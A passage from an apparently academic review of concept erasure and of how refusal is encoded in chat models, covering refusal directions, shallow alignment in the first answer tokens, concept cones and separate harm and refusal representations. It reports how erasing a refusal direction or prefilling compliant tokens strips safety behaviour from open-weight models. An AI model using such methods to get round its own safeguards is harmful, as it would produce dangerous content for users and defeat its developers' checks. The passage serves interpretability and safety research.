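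They also tested ordinary fine-tuning, with a control that most studies of recovery lack. They inserted a frozen LEACE layer into an image classifier, which hid the difference between two classes of image, then trained the block of layers just before it and a new output layer to tell the classes apart. They repeated the training with no eraser, with a random edit of the same size in place of the eraser, and with no eraser but the network's last block reset to random weights.

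| Training steps | No eraser | LEACE | Random edit | Reset block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.7% | 50.2% | 49.6% | 50.7% |
| 10 | 91.5% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 79.4% |
| 50 | 95.7% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 93.0% |
| 400 | 96.6% | 96.6% | 96.5% | 95.7% |

The network with the eraser rose from 50.2% to 91.7% in ten steps, but the control network without an eraser needed just as long. It also started at chance, because its output layer was new. The eraser therefore caused no measurable delay, and the jump alone is not good evidence that a hidden ability came back. The reset network learned more slowly, so the features from pretraining matter, but the experiment does not show whether these were features of the two target classes or general features useful for any image. Distinguishing these would require a network pretrained without the target classes.

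The test was small, using only six pairs of classes from one image dataset. The first measurement came at step ten, so the test would have missed a delay of fewer than ten steps. The fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on the other classes from about 84% to 39%, so an attacker who wanted to keep the rest of the model intact would have had to fine-tune more carefully.

These results separate two goals that are often both called "erasure". Guarding a *representation* means that certain predictors cannot recover the attribute from a given set of vectors. Guarding a *release* means that the attribute stays hidden whatever the recipient does with the files. For the hospital that shares only vectors, the two goals are nearly the same, and the remaining risk is that someone could recover the attribute with other predictors or side information. For an open-weight model, the goals differ greatly because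 the recipient also gets the model that produces the vectors. Even perfect linear guardedness on the day of release is therefore not evidence of tamper resistance. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from the weights, faces the same problem and needs its own evidence.

### What nonlinear erasure achieves and what it costs

A stronger eraser can at least help against people who cannot change the network. It has to make the whole distribution of activations the same for every class, whereas LEACE equalizes only the means. If the distributions are identical, the edited vector is statistically independent of the attribute, so no predictor can infer the attribute from that vector alone.

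Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, pursue independence with a measure that looks for hidden correlations. For an edited vector *Z* and an attribute *A*, it asks how large the covariance

Cov(f(Z), g(A))

can get when *f* and *g* range over a rich family of smooth functions. In the four-point example every linear *f* gives zero, but *f*(x) = *x₁x₂* does not. For suitable families, the covariance is zero for every pair of functions only if *Z* and *A* are independent. Earlier methods had mapped the vectors into a nonlinear feature space and erased the attribute linearly there, which stops linear predictors in that space but not nonlinear ones. Obliviator instead trains a series of small networks, each of which lowers the dependence a little further while trying to keep other information. On three standard tests with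 BERT, the best earlier methods left nonlinear probes 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Obliviator brought them down to about chance.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which uses a simpler tool, an orthogonal projection, and chooses the dimensions to delete so that the distributions match as closely as possible. The user decides how many dimensions to keep. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder to produce a vector independent of the attribute and a decoder to rebuild the original activation from that vector plus the attribute. If the decoder succeeds, the encoder must have kept everything except the attribute.

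All three teams used the biography test with BERT, but their classifiers were nonlinear. The first six rows of the table come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, who also ran an earlier nonlinear method called KRaM. The last three rows are approximate figures from Simai and colleagues.

| Edit | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Always guessing the most common answer | 53.5% | 33.5% |
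| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 of 768 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| LEOPARD without its initial LEACE step, keeping 10 | 58.8% | 53.4% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

LEACE removes one dimension to hide gender from linear predictors, but LEOPARD had to remove more than 600 to hide it from nonlinear ones, and profession accuracy fell by over 14 points. The newest method loses only about 6 points at a similar level of erasure, which means that much of the earlier loss came from the methods rather than the data. Akbari and colleagues found that erasure did less harm on activations from larger, more capable models, which seem to keep gender and profession more separate.

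These low gender scores do not guarantee that gender cannot be recovered. After erasure with KRaM, Saillenfest and Lemberger's probes predicted gender within three points of chance on the biographies. Akbari and colleagues tested KRaM and other earlier methods on the same kind of data, and their probes predicted gender at least eight points above chance for every method. Differences in how the two teams trained KRaM may explain part of this gap, but a stronger probe would also raise the score. Simai and colleagues do prove a guarantee, but it assumes perfect reconstruction, exact independence over the whole population, and remaining information that is itself unrelated to the attribute. Training on a finite sample can only approximate the first two, and the third fails for gender and profession because they are related.

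How much could a perfect eraser keep? *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper bound in terms of mutual information *I*, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another, and entropy *H*, the number of bits needed to specify a variable. Let *X* be the original activation, *A* the attribute and *Z* the edited vector. Because the eraser computes *Z* from *X* alone, knowing *A* as well as *X* tells us nothing more about *Z*, so

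I(Z; X) = I(Z; X, A) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A)

Perfect erasure means *I(Z; A)* = 0, which leaves

I(Z; X) = I(Z; X | A) ≤ H(X | A)

The paper assumes a finite set of possible activations, each occurring in only one class. The activation then determines the attribute, and *H(X | A)* equals *H(X)* − *H(A)*. So the unavoidable loss may be only the information in the attribute, which is at most one bit when there are two classes. The four points reach this limit. Specifying a point takes two bits, and the class accounts for one of them. Keeping only *x₂* preserves the other bit and gives no information about the class. An eraser that kept 1.5 bits would have to leak at least half a bit about the class.

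Real data may not allow any eraser to reach the bound, and losing one bit can hurt performance on a task that depends on it. In the biographies, profession is not independent of gender, so a vector that is independent of gender cannot predict everyone's profession perfectly. Finding a good eraser may also be infeasible. Belrose and colleagues conjecture in *LEACE* that no practical method can hide an attribute from every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They reason that a network could in principle encrypt an attribute, and an eraser would then have to find information it could not feasibly decode.

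### When the eraser adds information

A natural compromise is to match the covariances of the classes as well as their means, one step beyond LEACE. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, prove that this stops every quadratic predictor in the same sense that equal means stop every linear one. In the four-point example, it would stop a predictor from using the product *x₁x₂*. To test whether neural networks could still learn to classify images after such an edit, they edited the training images, trained networks of several designs on them, and measured how the loss fell as the amount of training data grew.

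Linear erasure with LEACE made learning harder for every network design, and widening the networks did not help much. The networks still learned because the images kept plenty of nonlinear information about their classes. Quadratic erasure slowed simple feedforward networks even more, but it backfired with two modern designs, Swin and ConvNeXt. Their loss stayed high for about 16 passes through the data, then dropped sharply and ended up lower than that of networks trained on the original images.

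The eraser itself had added information about the class. It applies a different transformation to each class in order to match the covariances with the smallest possible change. Pixel values lie between fixed limits, so the original images all lie inside a box, and each transformation skews that box into a different shape. The means and covariances then agree, but a sufficiently flexible network can learn to tell the shapes apart and so identify an image's class. Quirke and Belrose also tried a version that treats all classes alike. It cannot add information about the class, but it removes only part of the quadratic signal, and on some datasets networks learned faster after this erasure than after LEACE.

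He and colleagues found a similar effect on their chest X-rays. One existing method subtracts from each vector the part that a regression predicts from the patient's private attributes, so its edit also depends on the attributes it is meant to hide. Within diagnosis groups, a neural network detected chest tubes more easily from the edited vectors than from the unedited ones, with an AUROC higher by 0.066 to 0.142.

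An eraser can thus pass the test it was built for and still help someone recover the attribute by a different method. A claim of erasure always applies to a stated recoverer, with particular data, tools, side information and freedom to edit the network. LEACE's recoverer has the vectors used to fit the eraser and a linear predictor trained with a convex loss, but has no task labels and cannot change the network. Someone who downloads an open-weight model faces none of these limits.

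## The view that refusal is a thin switch

One view is that safety fine-tuning adds a small mechanism that controls whether a model attempts a request, and leaves nearly everything else as it was after pretraining. If so, researchers should be able to turn refusal off without making the model less capable, and most of the training's effect should appear at the start of an answer. Experiments since 2024 have supported both predictions in several families of open-weight models.

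### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some had preference training and others had only been fine-tuned on examples. In each model the researchers found one refusal direction. When they erased it, the model largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful requests, and a separate classifier judged many of the answers unsafe. Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless requests too.

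The view needs both halves of this result. Erasing the direction tests whether it is necessary for refusal, but a behaviour can depend on many things that do not control it. For example, a model that could no longer understand English would also stop refusing. Adding the direction tests whether it is sufficient, but adding it strongly enough might cause a refusal by a route that the model never uses for real harmful requests. Because each result makes the alternative explanation of the other less likely, together they suggest that the direction lies on the path that normally leads from a harmful request to a refusal.

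Arditi and colleagues ran standard benchmarks before and after the change, to check that they had not simply damaged the models. These included MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), ARC (school science questions), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods). The table gives the scores for the largest model in each family.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
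|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

On the first three tests, scores moved by at most 1.5 points, about as often up as down. Scores on TruthfulQA fell every time, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The researchers point out that its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss. So the switch is strikingly, though perhaps not perfectly, separate from everything else.

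These benchmarks measure general ability, and the safety classifier checks only whether an answer contains harmful content. Neither measures whether the newly compliant models answered harmful requests correctly or well. The experiment therefore shows that compliance can change while general ability stays the same. It is reasonable to infer that the models already had some ability to do the harmful tasks, since such a small edit is very unlikely to have taught them anything, but the experiment did not measure how much.

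The claim that refusal depends on the direction also has an exception. Arditi and colleagues ran a second set of 159 harmful requests with and without each developer's default instructions to the model. With the direction erased, Llama-2 70B complied with 62.9% of the requests without those instructions but only 4.4% with them. For Qwen 72B, the instructions made almost no difference (79.2% without and 78.0% with). Llama-2's instructions spell out safety rules while Qwen's are minimal, but further tests suggested that the wording does not fully explain the result. Llama-2, at least, seems to have some way of refusing that does not depend on the direction.

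The researchers warned that their findings might not hold for larger, proprietary or future models. They called the work an existence proof, not a careful study of how best to find such a direction. Their warning was justified, as *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that no single direction removed refusal in the newer gpt-oss-20b while leaving the output coherent.

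### What the direction might mean

The most important limit that Arditi and colleagues acknowledge is that they do not know what the direction represents. They call it a refusal direction because of its effect on refusal, but it could equally represent "harm", "danger", or something with no simple name.

The ambiguity comes from how researchers compute the direction, which is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. A chat model refuses nearly all of the harmful requests and nearly none of the harmless ones, so this difference cannot separate how harmful a request is from whether the model is about to refuse it.

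The direction may represent the decision to refuse, in which case erasing it disables that decision while the model still recognises harm. It may instead represent harm itself, so that erasing it stops the model from recognising harm but possibly leaves the mechanism for refusing intact and unused. The thin-switch view fits the first reading better. One of the paper's examples could support either reading. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B with the direction added declined on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The edit may have made the model represent yoga as harmful, or it may have made the model refuse and then give the kind of reason that usually accompanies a refusal.

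### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues found that refusal is also thin in a different way, in the model's output. They showed in 2024 that Llama-2-7B-Chat differs from its base model mainly in the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and the same was true of Gemma-7B. Gemma's chat version opened with the same three words in 96.7% of its replies to harmful requests. Starting the Gemma base model's replies with a short apology and refusal cut the share that were harmful from 85.4% to 1.0%. An apology without the refusal was less effective, leaving 14.1% for Gemma and 14.4% for Llama, so the opening has to commit the model to refusing.

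A little arithmetic shows why a change to the opening can be enough. The probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

where *h₁* is the answer's first token. Suppose training lowers the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second alone. The whole answer becomes 500 times less likely, although nothing has changed about how the model would continue once it had begun. In ordinary use this looks just like a model that has learned to avoid the entire answer.

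Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases when the first five tokens of its answer were compliant, and in 57.0% when the first forty were. Qi and colleagues then trained it further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, along with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. The two rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%. The model's divergence from the base model rose at later token positions, and its score on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

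This is evidence that refusal does not have to be confined to the opening. But the small number of examples needed gives the thin-switch view some support, because a model that learns from 256 examples to abandon a harmful answer could probably already detect that the answer was harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) supports this inference. It found that linear probes could separate harmful from harmless answers increasingly clearly as the answers grew longer, even though the models' behaviour was shallow. The researchers also inserted a marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through the answers, and the signal was much stronger at that marker than at the ordinary tokens. The models seem to have tracked harm throughout the answer but acted on it only when starting to reply.

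### Why training changes the opening most

The training data partly explains this. Qi and colleagues note that people who write example answers have no reason to write one that begins by helping with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely teaches it to recover from one. Preference data have a similar bias even outside safety. Qi, Qiu and colleagues report in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the features that distinguish a preferred answer are often concentrated in its early tokens.

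In June 2026, Lyu and colleagues derived the weaker training signal at later tokens from what they call autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a language model to continue in whatever way a text has begun. Suppose a model gives probability *p* to the token that a training example calls for. The loss is −log *p*, and its derivative with respect to that token's score, before the model converts scores to probabilities, is

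−(1 − p)

If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 2% and a later word 99%, the derivative has size 0.98 for the first word and 0.01 for the later one, so training changes the first prediction a lot and the later one hardly at all. Lyu and colleagues prove that under such conditions both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization mainly alter the opening and leave later predictions close to those of the base model.

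The proof assumes that the base model becomes nearly certain of each next token. When the researchers measured this probability on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it rose steeply over the first few positions and then levelled off. They treat values around 0.5 as high, since there are usually several good ways to continue a text. But at 0.5 the derivative is still half its maximum size. Autoregressive consistency therefore explains why the training signal weakens after the opening, but not why it would vanish. Lyu and colleagues also found that a model can go wrong long after it has begun to refuse, and conclude that extending refusal deeper into the answer is an incomplete goal.

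For training that penalises the harmfulness of a model's own answers, Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives a stronger result. Let *h_t* be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first *t* tokens. The contribution of position *t* to the gradient of expected harm is

E[ Cov( h_t , ∇ log P(y_t | y_<t) ) ]

where *y_t* is the token at that position and the covariance is over the tokens the model might choose there. Imagine that every answer opening with a refusal ends up harmless and every answer opening with agreement ends up harmful. After the opening, *h_t* is fixed. No later choice can change it, the covariance is zero, and training has no reason to alter later tokens. Young calls the position after which harm is settled the "harm horizon", and concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment however well anyone optimises them.

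That conclusion seems too strong for real training. A network uses the same parameters at every position, so an update meant for the opening also affects what comes later. Direct preference optimization also uses fixed pairs of answers and lowers the probability of the rejected one at every token, even if earlier tokens already settled whether it was harmful. This may be why *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, using preference training with the examples in a different order, achieved about three times the total suppression of unsafe answers that standard training did in all three models tested.

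Young proposes rewarding the model for turning back at every position. For positions beyond the harm horizon, the best response to this reward is to add a constant to the log-odds of producing a word that begins a refusal. If the base model would turn back 1% of the time, adding 5 to the log-odds raises this to about 60%. The training that Qi and colleagues did with 256 examples takes a similar approach.

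In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues interpret the same pattern less dismissively. They argue that early tokens get stronger training signals because every later prediction depends on them, and that safety training starts a change throughout the answer but does not finish it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the chat and base models diverged by about 1.8 at the start of the answer and about 0.5 some twenty tokens later.

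Bach and colleagues count "base-favored tokens" as a sign of unfinished training. These are tokens that the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. The count is weak evidence. Probabilities add up to one, so if two models differ, each must give some tokens a higher probability than the other does. Most of the base-favored tokens were punctuation and formatting, and the count was highest at the opening, where training had changed the model most.

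While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, the researchers penalised these tokens in proportion to how much more the base model favoured them than the fine-tuned model did. Among answers that had started badly, the share that went on to be harmful fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most benchmark scores stayed within about a point. The penalty magnifies an existing difference between the two models, so it can only help if that difference still favours safety after the opening. Fine-tuning had evidently affected more than the first few tokens in this model, but too weakly to change the outcome.

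Developers can also build a switch deliberately. *ShallowDefend*, from October 2026, describes models that write an assessment of the request and a decision before they reply. Reversing the decision made the replies safer or less safe accordingly. Arditi and colleagues applied the same two-way test to activations. The models stayed far from their base model throughout the answer, and the training made both the decision and the reply harder to subvert. A model can therefore have a clear switch even when training has changed it deeply.

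### The superficial safety alignment hypothesis

Li and Kim's *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (2024, later presented at ICLR 2026) turned the thin-switch view into a general claim. According to the hypothesis, safety training teaches a model that can carry out malicious requests to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, and gives it a few standard ways to refuse. Li and Kim call this choice the "reasoning direction" and treat it as a binary classification task. The term does not refer to a direction in activation space.

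The general superficial alignment hypothesis covers every kind of request, so a model's poor response may be due to pretraining or to later training. Li and Kim avoid this ambiguity by considering only models that already have the knowledge and reasoning for the harmful task. That makes the hypothesis cleaner, but nobody can cite it as evidence that the capability survives safety training, because that survival is close to a premise of the hypothesis.

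Li and Kim's evidence comes partly from activations. In 2024 experiments on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, they gave models a malicious request in three forms: alone, followed by the beginning of a refusal, and followed by the beginning of a compliant answer. In safety-trained models, the activations for the bare request were closer to those for the refusal version in every layer, including early ones. In models without safety training, they were closer to those for the compliant version. Li and Kim conclude that safety training reshapes the decision at several levels. This fits the idea of a two-way choice, but "superficial" is an odd word for a change that appears in every layer. They acknowledge this, writing that the word might become unnecessary if models could be taught to keep making the right choice throughout an answer. In NC State University's announcement of the paper,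 Li says the next step is to work on this continual re-evaluation.

The other evidence is that few components seem to matter for safety. Li and Kim removed different groups of units (input channels and output neurons) and measured the effect on safety and general usefulness. Only 1.3% to 1.4% of units mattered for safety but not for usefulness. Nguyen and colleagues review studies with similar findings. One traced safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and another attributed over 90% of the causal effect on safety to about 5% of neurons.

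Such percentages, like the finding of a single refusal direction, are hard to interpret without a comparison to an ability that everyone agrees is deep. Li and Kim also found a larger group of "complex" units that serve both safety and usefulness, so the 1.3% is only the part of the safety mechanism that is separate from the rest of the model.

If refusal is a simple classification, a model should be able to refuse without reasoning well. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) tested this by deactivating neurons critical for reasoning. The model's reasoning became much worse, but its safety behaviour hardly changed. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found the reverse, with models losing refusal but not their performance on reasoning tests. Together, these results suggest that refusal and reasoning rely on at least partly separate mechanisms, since each can fail without the other. This is probably the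 best argument for the thin-switch view, though it may apply less well to models such as gpt-oss, which reason about safety before they answer.

In their 2026 survey, Ulurmak and Kurban accept that the work on refusal directions gives causal evidence of a modular mechanism in the models tested, but they object to treating safety as a whole as a filter added on top. They similarly think the first-tokens result describes the models and attacks that Qi and colleagues studied and need not hold for every aligned model.

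Their objection is persuasive because safety training teaches more than refusal. A model may also learn to correct a false assumption while answering a question, or to disagree with a user who is wrong. Turning off refusals leaves most of these behaviors untested. TruthfulQA scores fell slightly in all five models in the table, which hints that at least some of these behaviors share mechanisms with refusal.

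## The view that refusal is a structured mechanism

On the view that refusal is a structured mechanism, "refusal" is a common name for several processes. A model has to recognise something about the request, settle on a response and give a reason, and each of these may vary from one kind of request to another. Chat models decline many requests that are not harmful, such as questions that leave out necessary details, requests to transcribe a recording when the model can handle only text, and questions about the model's childhood. If refusal were instead a single simple switch, all of these refusals should depend on it.

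### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate refusal direction for each of 11 kinds of request. Six kinds concern safety or content policy. Four come from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply carry out, and cover requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as human. The last kind consists of harmless requests that sound dangerous, used to test whether a model wrongly refuses them.

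The researchers compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma-2-9B, typical values were 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime were close, at 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and for harmless requests that sound dangerous were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. The directions formed two clusters, roughly one for safety and content policy and one for requests that the model could not sensibly answer. Neither sampling noise nor subject matter explains the differences, because directions computed from separate samples of the same kind had cosines of about 0.97 or more, and every kind covered many topics.

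A cosine of 0.5 is hard to interpret, though. Ten of the 11 directions start from the average activation of the same set of harmless requests. Suppose that this average and the averages for two kinds of refused request are all equally far apart. The three averages then form an equilateral triangle, so the angle at the harmless corner is 60 degrees, whose cosine is 0.5. Two kinds of refusal could therefore reach 0.5 with nothing in common except being unlike ordinary harmless requests, so only an intervention can show whether they share a mechanism.

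### Removing directions and adding them

When Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction from Gemma, refusals of most safety-related requests fell to nearly zero. Its refusal rates on the four non-safety categories of CoCoNot requests were still between 0.34 and 0.45. The paper gives a range of about 0.3 to 0.5 for all three models it tested, but some rates for Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B were lower, down to 0.11. The test used requests that Gemma had refused, so the other two models might have answered some of them even with the direction intact.

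Gemma's starting refusal rate was 1. Its result supports both views. At least a third of the non-safety refusals remained after the safety direction was removed, so they must depend on something else as well. But more than half stopped, even though they had nothing to do with safety.

The results of adding directions favoured the thin-switch view. When pushed strongly enough along any of the 11 directions, Gemma refused at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as one control knob, with nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests. But differences between directions are hard to see when the model refuses almost everything. At a lower strength, the direction for incomplete requests made Gemma refuse 94% of harmful requests and 47% of harmless ones, while the crime direction made it refuse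 every request of both kinds. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the directions approach near-identical behaviour at high strength.

The directions differed more clearly in the stated reasons for refusal. With the direction for requests that treat the model as human, every refusal in a sample of 25 from Gemma cited the model's nature or limits. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of the responses described the request as unclear. The pattern was weaker in Llama. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar pattern for refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals due to safety. Adding either direction generally increased refusals, and the part specific to each type changed the stated reason.

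A small calculation shows how the same directions can look like one knob when researchers add them and like several mechanisms when they remove them. Suppose a refusal of kind *i* has the activation *s + tᵢ*, where *s* is common to all refusals and *tᵢ* is specific to that kind. Let all these components have length one and be at right angles to each other. The directions for any two kinds then have a cosine of 0.5. Adding either one adds some of *s*, so the model refuses, and *tᵢ* affects the reason it gives. Removing the direction for kind 1 from a refusal of kind 1 leaves nothing. Removing it from a refusal of kind 2 leaves

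½s + t₂ − ½t₁

Half of the common component is still there, which may or may not be enough for a refusal.

Joad and colleagues offer more direct evidence for a common component, but their appendix weakens it. In their main results, removing a mixed direction, computed from all 11 kinds together, stopped between 69.5% and 87.1% of refusals, depending on the model. The appendix gives these same figures for directions built from other selections of prompts, and reports averages between 27% and 46% for the mixed directions.

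The directions for single kinds of refusal mostly had little effect on other kinds, which the researchers take as evidence of separate mechanisms. This evidence is also shaky, because the poor transfer may depend on which prompts were used to compute each direction. Two directions computed from different selections of prompts in one safety dataset stopped 1.8% and 75.8% of Gemma's refusals.

The findings of *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) are less compatible with a common component. The paper finds that a single direction controls safety refusals, while refusals in general contexts have a more complex geometry and a distinct structure. Removing a direction could alter general refusals, but it also made the model's answers much less coherent.

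### A shared core and a long tail

To look inside the directions, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation *x* as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here *b* is a constant vector, each *dⱼ* is the fixed direction of one feature, and *zⱼ* is how strongly that feature is active. For any token, nearly all the *zⱼ* are zero. Researchers use these features because they are often easier to interpret than individual neurons.

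The dictionary for Gemma had 16,384 features at each layer. For each kind of refusal, the researchers ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused requests than on harmless requests that the model answered, then compared the top 1,000 across kinds. Most of these features recurred across the lists, and the researchers call them a reusable core. The rest appeared for only one or a few kinds of refusal. Examples include a feature for requests to transcribe audio and another for demands to predict the future exactly.

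The paper reports a core of 878 to 893 features, depending on the layer, that appear in all 11 lists. But by its own pairwise counts, two of the lists share only 731 features, so the core cannot be larger than that. The overlap is still far above chance, since two random lists of 1,000 would share about 61 features. However, a push along the top ten features was enough to make the model refuse most requests, so lists of 1,000 probably include many features that hardly matter.

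It is also unclear what the core represents. Joad and colleagues had a language model label each feature based on the prompts that activated it most. The label for one shared feature was about harmful public messages when the prompts came from all the datasets, but about unsupported kinds of media when they came from CoCoNot. The feature may represent something general, such as a request that the model should not carry out, or the labels may mostly reflect which prompts the labelling model saw.

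### Concept cones

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched seven chat models for any direction that controls refusal, rather than starting from averages. Adding more of the direction had to make refusal more likely, and removing it had to stop refusals without changing answers to harmless requests.

They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone of *N* dimensions has *N* edges *b₁* to *b_N*, all at right angles, and contains every direction of the form

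r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

In two dimensions, this is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows. The coefficients cannot be negative, because a negative coefficient would weaken refusal along its edge while the others strengthened it.

The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in the models they tested. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions inside a cone worked poorly, especially in small models. Larger models may have more room for working directions, since each activation has 5,120 numbers in the largest Qwen model tested and 1,536 in the smallest. The finding that perpendicular directions all control refusal is stronger evidence than the infinite number of working directions in a cone, because a direction close to a working one will usually work too.

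Even perpendicular directions may belong to one mechanism. Within a single layer they do not interfere. If *r* and *v* have length one and *r · v* = 0, removing *v* from an activation *x* leaves its component along *r* unchanged:

r · (x − (v · x)v) = r · x

Even if two directions *r* and *v* are perpendicular, the next layer can carry information from one to the other. Suppose an activation has a component of 1 along each direction, and the next layer adds the *v* component to the *r* component, making the *r* component 2. Removing *v* first would leave it at 1. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of effect on 128 harmful requests, where removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

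They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer considered. They found several directions that nearly passed and still affected refusal, although each additional one tended to have less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these directions together weakened refusal more than removing one, but combining several ordinary refusal directions from different layers did not. This is good evidence that refusal in that model involves more than one mechanism.

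A direction found by searching might still play no part in the model's normal operation. Wollschläger and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that some text inputs suppress one of the independent directions, so the model's input can at least affect it. They also acknowledge that they optimised all the directions towards the same example answers, which may have prevented the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

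Their search also helps explain why TruthfulQA scores fell when Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the ordinary direction lowered the score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing a direction found by the search lowered it only to 56.7. Across the models, the drop was about 40% smaller on average with directions found by the search. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from an imprecise choice of direction rather than from a mechanism that refusal shares with truthful answering.

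### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

The ordinary refusal direction mixes harm with refusal, so Joad and colleagues also tried to isolate the decision to refuse. They first compared harmless requests that Gemma refused with harmless requests that it answered. This gave a direction with a cosine of 0.10 to the ordinary one, or 0.39 when they computed the ordinary one from a different dataset. The same comparison among harmful requests gave a direction with a cosine of 0.47 to the ordinary one. The two new directions had a cosine of only 0.28 with each other. The estimates from harmless requests are less stable, but they suggest that even the decision to refuse is not the same in every context.

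Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, also used cases in which a model wrongly accepts or refuses a request. They examined activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that the chat format adds. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The model appears to encode whether a request is harmful and then, a few tokens later, whether to refuse it.

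The researchers computed a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the request. According to slides by Zhao and colleagues, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another test to distinguish them. They described a request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. For a harmless request such as making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

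The change to "Certainly" is persuasive, because a direction that merely produced refusals would not make the model answer yes. The other half of the test is less persuasive. When the request was harmful, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". But this direction pushes the model towards "No" whatever the request, so that answer does not show that the model's judgement stayed the same. A reader commenting on the researchers' online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, made the related objection that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by producing words that express refusal.

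Other work finds a similar separation. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the harm and refusal directions are close together in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and furthest apart in the late ones, with a similar structure in five model families. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that harm detection took place in the middle layers, while the change that accompanied a refusal was largest in the late ones. The two had a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. Such low cosines show that harm and refusal are geometrically distinct. They do not show that the two act independently, as the work on cones makes clear, and a model that refuses because it detects harm must connect them somewhere.

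### When refusal fails but the judgement survives

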